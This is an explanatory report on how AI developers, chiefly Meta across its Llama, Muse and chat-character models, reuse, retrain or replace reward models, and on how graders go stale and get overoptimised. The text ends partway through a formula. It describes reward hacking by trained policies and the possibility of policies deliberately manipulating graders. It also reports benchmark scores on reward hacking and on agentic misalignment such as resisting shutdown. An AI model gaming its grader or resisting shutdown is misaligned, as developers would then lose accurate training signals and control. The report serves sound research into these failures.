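# How AI developers reuse, retrain or replace reward models between releases: the public record

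## What a reward model is and what can change between releases

A reward model is a model that scores a language model's answers during training. Developers use one because nobody has found a formula for a good answer. People can usually tell which of two answers is better, so a developer collects such comparisons, trains a reward model to predict them, and then trains the language model to score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers now also use other scorers, including ordinary chatbots prompted to mark answers and programs that run tests on code. A *grader* is anything that scores answers in training, and the *policy* is the language model whose answers it scores.

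A developer that has finished one model already has a reward model when it starts on the next. It can reuse that reward model, retrain it or replace it with something else. The choice matters because the model being trained moves toward whatever outputs the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. If a developer uses the same reward model for several releases, the same mistakes can affect all of them.

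### How a grader trains a policy

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) describes a short loop in which the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser slightly adjusts the policy's weights. If two answers to a prompt score 2 and 0, the average is 1, so the update makes the first answer more probable and the second less. The loop runs over thousands or millions of batches. Most set-ups also keep a frozen copy of the starting policy and subtract a penalty from the score as the trained policy moves away from it.

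No person reviews the answers during this loop. If the policy produces a kind of answer that scores well without being better, the update still makes that kind of answer more common. Raising the score by exploiting the grader's errors in this way is called reward hacking.

The classic reward model is a converted language model. In *RLHF Workflow*, an open recipe for the whole process, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) start from a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT, training on example answers). This is the reward model's *starting checkpoint*, the saved model whose weights it begins from. They replace the last layer with one that outputs a single number, then train the resulting model on *preference data*, pairs of answers with a label for the better one.

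The training rule comes from Bradley and Terry's 1952 model of paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, and σ for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. The model puts the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer at σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), and the loss for one pair is

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

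Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, which gives a probability of σ(1.5), or about 0.82, and a loss of about 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70, so training would sharply raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected one's.

The training loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. This means the raw scores of two separately trained reward models have no common zero point. If a developer replaces its reward model between releases, it can't conclude from a higher average score that the new policy is better.

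### Judges, generative reward models and verifiers

A *generative reward model*, or GenRM, writes out its reasoning before it gives a score or a ranking. A *judge* does much the same, but it is a general language model with no special training as a grader. The developer gives it instructions, the user's question and the answers, and asks for a verdict. The RLHF Book reprints an early judge prompt with instructions to consider helpfulness, accuracy and depth, avoid favouring longer answers, and end with a fixed code for A, B or a tie. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) classes judges as the most common kind of generative reward model. The distinction is still useful because any new chatbot can serve as a judge as soon as it is ready, whereas a GenRM needs its own training run.

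The written criteria in such a prompt are a *rubric*. A *verifier* checks an answer against tests, rules or a reference solution. Malik and colleagues (2025) used both to build *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models. They had GPT-4o use rubrics to judge whether an answer complied with a harmful request, and they used small programs to check whether answers followed instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

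Benchmarks from 2025 don't settle which kind of grader is best. *Think Twice* (2025) reports a classic reward model that scored 95.1 on the original RewardBench but only 70.9 on another test, RM-Bench. Generative models closed some of the gaps but didn't consistently win. On RewardBench 2, a classic reward model with 8 billion parameters came first with 84.1, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 79.5 as a judge. Those judges are now old, and the ranking may well have changed.

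### Why a grader goes stale

A reward model's preference data contains answers written by a particular policy. As a new policy trains against the reward model, its answers move away from those in the data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give length as an example. If the longer answer was always better in the training pairs, the reward model learns that longer is better and applies that rule to answers far longer than any in its data, even when the extra length no longer helps.

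Training can move a policy very far from where it started. Dong and colleagues cite a measurement from Anthropic's early RLHF work, in which an answer's probability under the trained policy was on average more than exp(25), or about 72 billion, times its probability under the starting policy. A reward model trained only on the starting policy's answers then has to score text that the starting policy would almost never have written.

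A new release probably widens the gap, since the next policy may have a new base model and phrase its answers differently even before reinforcement learning begins. Lambert advises collecting preference data "on-policy", here meaning on answers from the current family of models, because different models write in different patterns. Lambert adds that the need for such data is poorly documented.

The most direct evidence comes from Malik and colleagues, who trained one policy against 17 different reward models. The policy was the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and it averaged 54.1 over nine tasks before this training. With decent reward models, it roughly matched the 60.3 scored by a related model trained directly on the same preference data. But when the reward model had a different starting checkpoint from the policy, scores dropped sharply, and some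 reward models that ranked near the top of the benchmark often failed to improve the policy at all. A mismatch in training prompts also lowered scores.

One of the mismatched starting points, Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, shares a base model with Tulu 3. Malik and colleagues conclude that one should copy a good reward model's recipe rather than its checkpoint. If a difference in fine-tuning can make a reward model work poorly, a new base model plausibly can too, though this extrapolates from a single 8-billion-parameter policy. Meta has measured how reward models get worse as they age in a chat product.

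### The overoptimisation curve

The best-known measurement of what happens when a policy trains too long against an imperfect reward model dates from 2022. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, needed far more preference labels than they could buy, so they replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

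The gold score rose, levelled off and fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. To describe the curve they measured how far the policy had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

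Here α sets the gain per unit of distance and β sets how fast the grader's errors eat it up. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to answers outside the reward model's training data, which is to say, to staleness. The peak is where the slope is zero:

R′(d) = α − β log d − β = 0, so log d = α/β − 1, and d = exp(α/β − 1).

The second derivative, −β/d, is negative, so this is a maximum. Substituting this value of d into the formula gives a gold score of βd.

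With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when d = exp(1.5), about 4.5, or a KL divergence of about 20. It falls to 1.35 at d = 8 and to zero at d = exp(2.5), about 12.2, where the policy is no better than when it started. If a better grader lowers β to 0.35, the peak moves to d = 6.4, a KL divergence of about 41, and the gold score there rises to 2.2. This modest improvement in the grader roughly doubles how far the policy can move, measured in KL divergence, before the gold score starts to fall. In the experiments, larger reward models did have a smaller β, while α hardly changed with size.

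Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 generation, which would count as tiny today. Their formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near that point. Using a simulated grader also leaves out the gap between what labellers mark as better and what people want. Gao and colleagues warned that their policies were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, so the curve may not extend to policies that can.

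In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. They found the same shape, so removing the reward model apparently doesn't prevent overoptimization.

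More data helps, but slowly. In Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable gain grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Going from 100,000 comparisons to 200,000 raises √log M by only about 3%. They checked the data term with a 70-billion-parameter gold grader, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their tests picked or reweighted answers from a fixed policy without training a policy, so they measure the gain from more data of the same kind, not the gain from fresh data from a new policy.

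### Rounds of training and releases

The standard remedy for staleness is to stop, collect new preferences on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and carry on. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies for this. Split a journey of length d into k rounds of length d/k, each with a fresh grader, and the total becomes

k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

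Using k rounds adds β·d·log k to the gold score. With the invented numbers above, using two rounds instead of one at d = 8 raises the gold score from 1.35 to about 3.6. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and the researchers expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment for four rounds, again with a simulated gold grader and very small models (a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters). Retraining helped. With a single round, the gold score went negative once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive. The gains shrank after the third round for most methods, and some overoptimisation remained with every method they tried.

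They compared what to carry forward from one round to the next. Pooling the preference data from all rounds and training a new reward model on it, from the same starting checkpoint each time, worked best. Training on only the newest data did worse. Averaging the scores or weights of old and new reward models gave no clear gain over using the newest model alone, although with the larger reward models, averaging scores came close to pooling the data. Restarting the policy each round was also safer than continuing with the previous round's policy, because a policy that had already overoptimised was hard to correct.

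Some methods update the grader much more often. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the policy being trained is itself a generative reward model (GenRM), and a second model scores the critiques it writes. Each training step updates the second model before it scores any critiques, because a model trained only on early critiques may score later ones inaccurately.

All of these changes happen while training one model. The base model stays the same and the policy changes in small steps. Between releases, the developer may change the base model, the prompts and its idea of good behaviour all at once. The two kinds of change are also independent. A developer could update a reward model five times while training one model, then use the last version unchanged on the next. A published account of updates between training rounds therefore doesn't show whether the reward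 model changed between releases.

### Four parts and three choices

A grader comes apart into pieces that a developer can carry over or change separately.

| Part | What it is | What a change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | The saved model whose weights the grader begins from | A new training run |
| Preference data | Pairs of answers with a label for the better one | New answers and labels, then a new training run |
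| Rubric | Written criteria for a judge or GenRM | An edit to a text |
| Kind of grader | Reward model, GenRM, judge or verifier | Usually a new set-up for scoring |

Not every grader has all four. A classic reward model usually has no rubric, a judge has no preference data of its own, and a program that runs unit tests has neither.

A developer *reuses* a grader when it scores the new policy with the same grader weights. It *retrains* the grader when it keeps the same kind of grader but gives it new weights, using new data, a newer starting checkpoint or both. It *replaces* the grader when it switches to a different kind, or to one that somebody else built. These categories are not sharply separated. For example, a developer that keeps its judge but rewrites the rubric has reused the weights and still changed what earns a high score. In this report, *refresh* means any such change from one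 release to the next, and *grader lineage* means the record of which weights, data and rubrics went into a grader and which models it scored.

The experiments above tend to support keeping the old data and retraining the weights on a checkpoint close to the new policy, though they used small models and none followed a real product from one release to the next. Cost is also a reason to reuse preference data. Lambert puts a small contract for human preference data at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks or so, and calls collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, no open model had come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

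A developer's publications may show what it built the grader from, what it trained the grader on, what it changed since the last release, and what reason it gave for the change. Where a developer doesn't say, the answer is unknown, and the lack of any mention of a change is not evidence that it kept the old grader.

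## Meta's Llama and Muse models: from detailed reports to near silence

Meta published most of this information for Llama 2 in 2023 and a good part of it for Llama 3 in 2024. It has disclosed much less about what scored the answers of its later models, Llama 4 and the Muse family.

### Llama 2: new comparisons every week

Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) covers a single release, so it mostly documents how Meta kept its reward models current as the policy, Llama 2-Chat, improved. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety because the two qualities can conflict, and it suspected that a single model would struggle to score both. For example, detailed instructions for making a bomb may help the person asking but are unsafe.

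Annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers from different variants of the chat model and chose the better one. They also rated how much better it was on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected helpfulness and safety judgements separately, with different guidelines for each.

Both reward models started from checkpoints of the chat model. Meta wanted the reward model to know whatever the chat model knew, since a mismatch could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations, presumably because it couldn't recognise them as false. This fits the later finding by Malik and colleagues that policies did worse when their reward model started from a different checkpoint than they did. Meta doesn't say whether it used a newer chat checkpoint each time it retrained the reward models.

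Meta collected the 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. The last four batches supplied 55% of the data, so even a reward model trained on all of it learned mostly from the answers of recent chat models. The average example also grew from 547 tokens to 1,008, partly because Meta asked for longer conversations.

Before each new round of tuning, Meta gathered comparisons of its latest chat models' answers to keep the reward model accurate. Each improvement in the chat model changed the kind of answers it wrote, and a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it hasn't seen the new kind. For the claim about accuracy, Meta cites a 2020 paper rather than a measurement on Llama 2. It later measured the effect in CharacterFlywheel, its study of chat characters.

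Before Meta had its own comparisons, it trained its reward models on seven public datasets with about 1.5 million comparisons, including sets from Anthropic and OpenAI. It kept these datasets in the mix afterwards because they did no visible harm and might make reward hacking harder. Meta trained the final safety reward model on all of its own safety data and Anthropic's harmlessness data, plus about 10% helpfulness data.

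To use the strength ratings, Meta added a margin m to the standard loss:

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m).

In the larger of the two versions it tested, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for near-ties. In the earlier example, with scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the loss without a margin is about 0.20, so training has little left to correct. With m = 3, the loss is 1.70, so training keeps pushing the scores apart even though their order is already right. The larger margin raised the helpfulness model's accuracy only slightly, from 79.1% to 80.7% on "significantly better" pairs and from 62.5% to 62.9% on average.

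Meta held out 1,000 examples from every batch for testing. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each final reward model agreed with the annotators, where random guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model and test | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |
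| Safety model, safety pairs | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |

GPT-4, which Meta prompted as a judge, scored 58.6 on the helpfulness pairs and 58.1 on the safety pairs. The averages are low mainly because of the near-ties, which became much more common as the chat model improved and annotators had to choose between two good answers. A fall in accuracy from one batch to the next therefore doesn't prove that a reward model has become stale, because the newer pairs may be harder to tell apart.

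### Five versions of the chat model

Meta used the improving reward models to train five successive chat models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. At first it relied on *rejection sampling*. The latest chat model generated several answers to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned the chat model on the answer that the best reward model at the time scored highest. After the fourth version, Meta added proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that uses every score to adjust the chat model directly.

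PPO needs one score per answer, so Meta had to combine its two reward models. It used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as risky or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. A fixed cut-off only works if the scores keep roughly the same meaning, which the standard loss doesn't guarantee. Meta added a term to the safety model's loss, and the share of unsafe answers that the model caught at a cut-off of 0.5 rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. A developer that retrains such a reward model would presumably have to check the cut-off again.

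Up to the third version, RLHF-V3, Meta fine-tuned each chat model only on samples from the previous one, and some skills got worse. RLHF-V3, for example, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions, which it says largely solved the problem. But older reward models had picked those samples, and Meta doesn't mention rescoring them. The older reward models may therefore have continued to influence the chat model after Meta stopped using them.

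Meta also looked for signs of overoptimisation. It trained another reward model on public preference data only and checked whether its scores diverged from those of the main reward models, much as Gao and colleagues compared proxy scores with gold scores. Meta saw no divergence and suggested that the regular updates might be the reason. This was a fairly weak check, since the main reward models had also trained on public data and could share some of its errors. Another comparison did hint at bias, as Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT less often when GPT-4 judged the responses than when Meta's own reward models did, though it still won more than 60% of the time.

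### Llama 3: a familiar method with new parts

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) makes it possible to compare Meta's graders across two releases.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models | Two, for helpfulness and safety | One, "covering different capabilities" |
| Starting checkpoint | Chat model | Pretrained model, before chat tuning |
| Loss | Margin for stronger preferences | No margin |
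| Ranking | Chosen over rejected | The same, with an edited answer on top for some prompts |
| Rounds | Five RLHF versions | Six rounds |
| Use of the scores | Picking answers for fine-tuning, later also PPO | Picking and filtering answers for fine-tuning |

Meta dropped the margin because it helped less and less as the data grew. It also discarded pairs in which annotators had marked one response as only slightly or marginally better, the kind that Llama 2's reward models had ranked least accurately.

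After ranking two answers, annotators could now improve the better one, either by rewriting it or by giving the model feedback and having it try again. This produced a ranking of edited over chosen over rejected, which contains three pairs instead of one. The edited answer is also better than either of the two the models first wrote.

Meta doesn't explain why it started the reward model from the pretrained model, although a year earlier it had argued for starting from chat checkpoints. Using the pretrained model means the starting point can stay the same while the chat model changes. In each of the six rounds, Meta collected new comparisons and trained the reward model on all the preference data it had so far. This resembles the approach that did best in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

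To train the policy, however, Meta used mainly the latest batches of preference data, because it wanted the pairs to resemble the current policy's output. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one without a reward model. Meta had also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

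In the recipe Meta settled on, the reward model picked the best of 10 to 30 answers to each prompt for fine-tuning and rated the quality of training examples. It never scored answers inside a reinforcement learning loop. This probably limits the damage from the reward model's errors, because the model being trained can still learn from a bad pick but can't adjust its answers to the reward model's scores thousands of times within a round.

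Besides using the reward model, Meta prompted Llama 3 checkpoints to rate training examples, for instance on accuracy and tone. These ratings often disagreed with the reward model's. Meta kept an example if either one rated it highly, because this identified the largest share of good examples in an internal test. For synthetic coding problems, Meta used verifiers: a parser, a linter (a program that flags suspicious code) and unit tests that Llama 3 wrote.

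Some coding answers mixed prose with code fragments that wouldn't run on their own. Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to judge these, giving one point for correctness and one for style, and kept only the answers that earned both points. Benchmark scores then fell because the filter had removed too many of the hard problems. Meta then revised the answers to some of the hardest problems until the judge accepted them. This recovered the hard problems, but repeated attempts also make it more likely that the judge will accept a bad answer by mistake.

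At each stage, including the reward model stage, Meta averaged models from experiments with different data or settings. The reward model used in a given round may therefore have come from several training runs, which makes its lineage harder to trace.

### What passed from Llama 2 to Llama 3

The method clearly carried over from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Meta describes Llama 3's loss, annotation process and rounds of training by reference to Llama 2's, noting the differences. But in describing reward modelling and preference data, Meta doesn't say whether it reused any Llama 2 reward model or any of the 1.4 million Llama 2 comparisons.

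Meta's account doesn't make clear whether the Llama 3 reward model was trained on the Llama 2 comparisons. Meta says it used "all the preference data that is available at the time", which could include them. But its statistics cover data "used for Llama 3 alignment", and they give each domain's share of the comparisons (82% general English, 7% code, 6% reasoning and tools, and 5% other languages) without a total that would show whether the older data was included.

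Cost would have been a reason to reuse the preference data. In the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert estimated, partly from rumours, that Meta had spent $10–20 million or more on it. But Lambert also doubted that preferences collected on one model's answers would help to train another, and described a failed attempt at the AI company Hugging Face, which was working with a small data contract. Neither point is evidence of what Meta did.

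### Llama 4: unnamed judges

Meta's launch post for Llama 4, *The Llama 4 herd* (April 2025), mentions judging only in connection with fine-tuning data. Meta used Llama models "as a judge" to tag examples as easy, and removed more than half of the data. It removed 95% for Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters previewed in the same post. Tagging examples as easy is a different task from scoring the policy's answers. Meta doesn't say which Llama models did the judging, as a DeepLearning.AI article, *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, also noted.

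That scoring happened in the next stage, online reinforcement learning, which Meta's new recipe placed between light supervised fine-tuning and light DPO. Meta says it chose prompts by measuring how often the policy passed each one and favouring the harder ones. For Behemoth, it also dropped prompts "with zero advantage", meaning that all the sampled answers had earned the same score. These steps all depend on a score or a pass mark, but Meta doesn't say whether it came from a reward model, a judge, verifiers or some combination.

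This gap matters more than it would have for Llama 3, because Meta began to rely more heavily on its grader while disclosing less about it. The Llama 3 reward model selected training examples, whereas online reinforcement learning uses each score directly to update the policy's weights, which leaves more room for overoptimisation.

Meta doesn't appear to have followed the post with a full technical report. Despite its official-sounding title, *The Llama 4 Herd* (January 2026) is an independent synthesis of public material and carries a notice that it isn't an official Meta publication. Its abstract lists the same three stages of post-training as the launch post.

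### Muse Spark: evaluation in detail, training in outline

Meta announced Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 in *Introducing Muse Spark*, as the first product of "a ground-up overhaul" of its AI work. Such an overhaul would be an obvious occasion to replace old graders, but the post doesn't mention any, old or new, and doesn't contain the words "reward model", "judge" or "grader".

Meta does state that the reinforcement learning "maximizes correctness subject to a penalty on thinking time". The reward therefore had at least two parts, and the penalty alone was apparently enough to change how the model reasoned. Meta reports that on some tests, including AIME, a mathematics competition, the model first improved by thinking for longer. The penalty then led it to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and it later lengthened its reasoning again and improved further.

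It is less clear how Meta judged correctness. A verifier can check answers in mathematics, but health advice rarely has a single right answer. Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians on Muse Spark's health training data but doesn't say whether any of them wrote rubrics or labelled preferences for a grader. *Life After Llama*, another DeepLearning.AI article, lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed.

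Meta then published a much longer document, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, on 28 April. Its chapters cover catastrophic risks, resistance to attacks, model behaviour and content safety, but none covers how Meta trained the model. The report does include results for reward hacking on the benchmark ImpossibleBench. Muse Spark had a rate of 0.0%, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, compared with 2.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is a good result for the finished model but weak evidence about the training grader, because a low rate could come from a grader that was hard to exploit or from training that discouraged reward hacking in particular.

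In July Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, which "builds upon" version 1.0 according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). This report has no chapter on training methods either, although it has a section on the model's own feedback about its training data. Between the two versions, the score on a test of agentic misalignment, such as resisting shutdown, fell from 47.7 to 1.1 (lower is better). A change that large in three months suggests that Meta altered something substantial in the training. It could have been the grader, the rubric, the prompts or the fine-tuning examples, and the test scores don't show which.

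Some of the score changes probably also reflect changes to the tests. On StrongREJECT v2, which tests whether attackers can get a model to break content rules, attacks on Muse Spark 1.0 succeeded 44.6% of the time in the April report but 25.2% in the July report. Over the same period, the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.7% to 51.0%. Both models are unlikely to have become so much safer without a new version number, so Meta probably changed the attacks, the scoring or the settings. Muse Spark 1.1's rate of 0.5% should therefore be compared with the 25.2%. On the agentic misalignment test, Gemini's score barely changed, so Muse Spark's improvement there looks real.

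### Later Muse releases

Meta has kept releasing new versions quickly since then. *Muse Spark 1.3*, a page on Meta's developer site, also lists a version 1.2, so Muse Spark has had at least four releases in 2026.

Muse Image, Meta's image model from July, learned to check and refine its own pictures. In a statement carried by Hindustan Times' *Meta unveils Muse media generation models, and signals shift to proprietary AI*, Meta said that it hadn't designed this behaviour, and that it emerged in reinforcement learning because refined images were better and earned "higher reward". Meta didn't specify in the statement what assigned the reward.

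Muse Glimmer has the most technical documentation of the later releases. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (Abtahizadeh, Aghamelu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a 30-billion-parameter model with open weights that Meta distilled from the larger Muse Spark by training it to imitate that model's outputs. Meta's model card, which the software company Unsloth reposted under the same title, mentions reinforcement learning with "safety-specific reward signals" that penalised violations of Meta's policies and rewarded helpful answers to legitimate requests. The card does not specify whether a reward model, a judge or something else produced these signals.

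Distillation also makes a grader's influence harder to trace. Whatever graded Muse Spark helped shape its outputs, and Muse Glimmer then learned from those outputs. According to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Glimmer*, Meta also used on-policy distillation in post-training. The smaller model writes answers and a teacher model scores them token by token, which makes the teacher a kind of grader. DataNorth names Muse Spark as the teacher in pre-training but doesn't name one for post-training. The model card recommends using Muse Glimmer to judge other models' outputs. A developer that uses it to score answers in training could pass on preferences that began with Muse Spark's undisclosed grader.

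In October Meta released two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. It said they build on its earlier work "across pretraining and reinforcement learning", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. That would be true whether Meta had kept, retrained or replaced Muse Spark's graders.

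## Meta's chat characters: four dated reward models tested on each other's data

Meta has published little about the graders used for Llama 4 and Muse, but it has described those behind one of its chat products in detail. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) follow 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers tested four reward models from September to December 2024, each on the preference data from all four dates. This measures how well a reward model judges data newer than its own, although how much the age gap affects its judgments is open to doubt.

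### One cycle of the chat model

Each cycle started when Meta released a version. Users chatted with it, and so did contractors and Meta staff through an internal interface. Meta filtered the conversations for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and sampled the rest under limits, such as a cap of 3% of the conversations from any single character.

Annotators then compared pairs of answers by how engaging they were. In "static" chats, they read an existing conversation and judged alternatives for its last answer. In "interactive" chats, they talked to the character themselves and judged its answers after each turn. The alternatives came from a pool of models or from a model prompted to rewrite an answer. Meta filtered the pairs by differences in length and emoji count so that the reward model wouldn't learn to score length or emoji use instead of quality.

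Next, Meta retrained its reward models on all the comparisons collected so far, always starting from Llama 3.1 70B. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) also retrained its reward model from the same starting weights each time, using all the labels to date. One of Meta's reward models scored single answers and supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Another compared two answers and helped with evaluation.

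The policy also started from Llama 3.1 70B. Meta trained it with supervised fine-tuning, partly on answers the reward model had picked, then a small round of DPO for urgent fixes, then reinforcement learning. The DPO data included preference data from Llama 3.1, so Meta reused some comparisons from its general-purpose model, though to train the policy directly.

Finally, Meta ran an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users got the new version while others kept the old one. Each group typically received 10% of the traffic for a week. Meta measured engagement breadth, which is roughly how many people used the characters in a given period, and engagement depth, which is how much those people used them. After launch, Meta released eight versions in about seven months, so each cycle took around a month.

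Because the base model never changed, the experiment can't show what happens to a reward model when a developer moves to a new base model.

### Accuracy on newer data

The table gives the share of pairs on which each reward model agreed with the annotators. Each model is named after the date of the last batch in its training data. Italics mark batches newer than that date.

| Reward model | Chats | 23 Sept batch | 18 Oct batch | 18 Nov batch | 29 Dec batch |
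|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Static | 0.725 | *0.572* | *0.558* | *0.575* |
| October | Static | 0.715 | 0.721 | *0.557* | *0.555* |
| November | Static | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | *0.619* |
| December | Static | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 |
| September | Interactive | 0.608 | *0.503* | *0.500* | *0.513* |
| October | Interactive | 0.634 | 0.644 | *0.510* | *0.521* |
| November | Interactive | 0.645 | 0.624 | 0.628 | *0.546* |
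| December | Interactive | 0.644 | 0.631 | 0.648 | 0.669 |

The September model scores 0.225 above chance (0.5) on its own static batch. That margin falls by 68%, to 0.072, on the October batch 25 days later. The loss is 74% on the November batch and 67% on the December batch, so nearly all of it has already appeared by October. The October model loses 74% of its margin on the next batch, and the November model loses 47%.

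The results look worse for interactive chats. The September model's edge on these chats falls from 0.108 to 0.003, a loss of 97%, and on the November batch it does no better than chance. The October model loses 93% of its edge on the next batch, and the November model loses 64%.

Retraining on the pooled data restores the scores. The December model gets 0.742 on the December static batch and between 0.735 and 0.754 on the older ones, so adding new comparisons didn't make it worse at judging old ones. Wolf and colleagues also got their best results by pooling data, though their experiments were much smaller.

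### Did Meta hold out the test pairs?

These losses are measured from each model's high score on its own batch, and they may be overstated if the model trained on the pairs used to test it. A reward model can partly memorise its training pairs, and it then scores higher on them than it would on new pairs from the same month. Nie and colleagues don't say whether Meta held out the pairs used to test a model on its own batch. They do say, in a passage about a different measure, that Meta kept conversations for offline evaluation separate from training conversations.

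The table gives reason to suspect that the models memorised their training data. On static chats, every score on a batch that the model had trained on is at least 0.715, and every score on a newer batch is at most 0.619. If the data had drifted gradually, the September model should have done worse on December's pairs than on October's, but it did slightly better. Memorisation would produce such a sharp break, but so would large differences between the batches.

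A separate experiment in *CharacterFlywheel* better shows how much fresh data can add. Three annotators judged each of a set of pairs from user traffic, and Meta split the set into training and test data. On labels from one randomly chosen annotator, the single-answer reward models scored 59–60% after training, at most about one point better than a baseline without this training. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, they scored about 71%, compared with 67% for the baseline. Both gains are much smaller than those in the table above, where adding a batch raises the score on that batch by 12 to 17 points.

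Meta doesn't say how many annotators labelled each pair in the four batches. If only one did, a held-out score of 0.725 looks implausibly high. If the September model's true score on new September pairs was 0.60, for example, its edge over chance would fall from 0.10 to 0.072 on the next batch, a loss of 28% instead of 68%. If Meta kept only pairs with unanimous labels, 0.725 is believable and the 68% loss may be real.

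Some comparisons in the table avoid this problem because none of the reward models had seen the test data. On December's static pairs, the September, October and November models scored 0.575, 0.555 and 0.619. The November model beat the October model by about six points, so the November data seems to have helped. But on November's static pairs, the October model did no better than the September one (0.557 against 0.558). Fresher data helped in one case out of two, and the model with fresher data also had more data. Nie and colleagues don't give batch sizes or error bars. If there were 1,000 test pairs, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, so the smaller differences could easily be noise.

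On the pooled static data up to December, accuracy rose from 0.652 for the September model to 0.746 for the December model. Nie and colleagues interpret this as preference quality building up. But each later model had also trained on more of the batches in that test, so its score would rise even if it had only memorised them.

### What changed besides the policy

Even if the loss is real, the policy's new answers may not be the only cause. Several other things changed between batches.

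Characters could draw pictures on request from version 9, released on 11 September, and unprompted from version 10, released on 30 September. The second change came between the September and October batches, where the September model's accuracy drops sharply. Meta also changed the questions it asked annotators as it added features and noticed more failures.

Changes to the annotation guidelines are a weaker explanation. Nie and colleagues say old and new batches worked well together because the guidelines were consistent, but they also say that Meta adjusted the guidelines after version 12, released on 25 November, to reduce emoji use. If this had been a major cause, the drop from November to December should stand out, but it is the smallest of the three. The annotators' tastes may also have shifted. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) warns that a model trained on a fixed set of someone's choices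 may fail to predict that person's later ones.

A change in the policy alone can still make a reward model less accurate. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) trained small policies on tasks where a formula set the labels, such as counting the different nouns in a short text. The formula never changed, but the reward model still needed fresh labels to score the policy's new answers accurately.

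Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why. A reward model can't reproduce human preferences perfectly, so training finds the best compromise for the answers in its data. Once the policy writes different answers, a different compromise would be better, and no amount of extra data from the old policy will find it. Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old pairs with new weights. For answers a and b to a prompt, the weight is

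w = [π_new(a) · π_new(b)] / [π_old(a) · π_old(b)],

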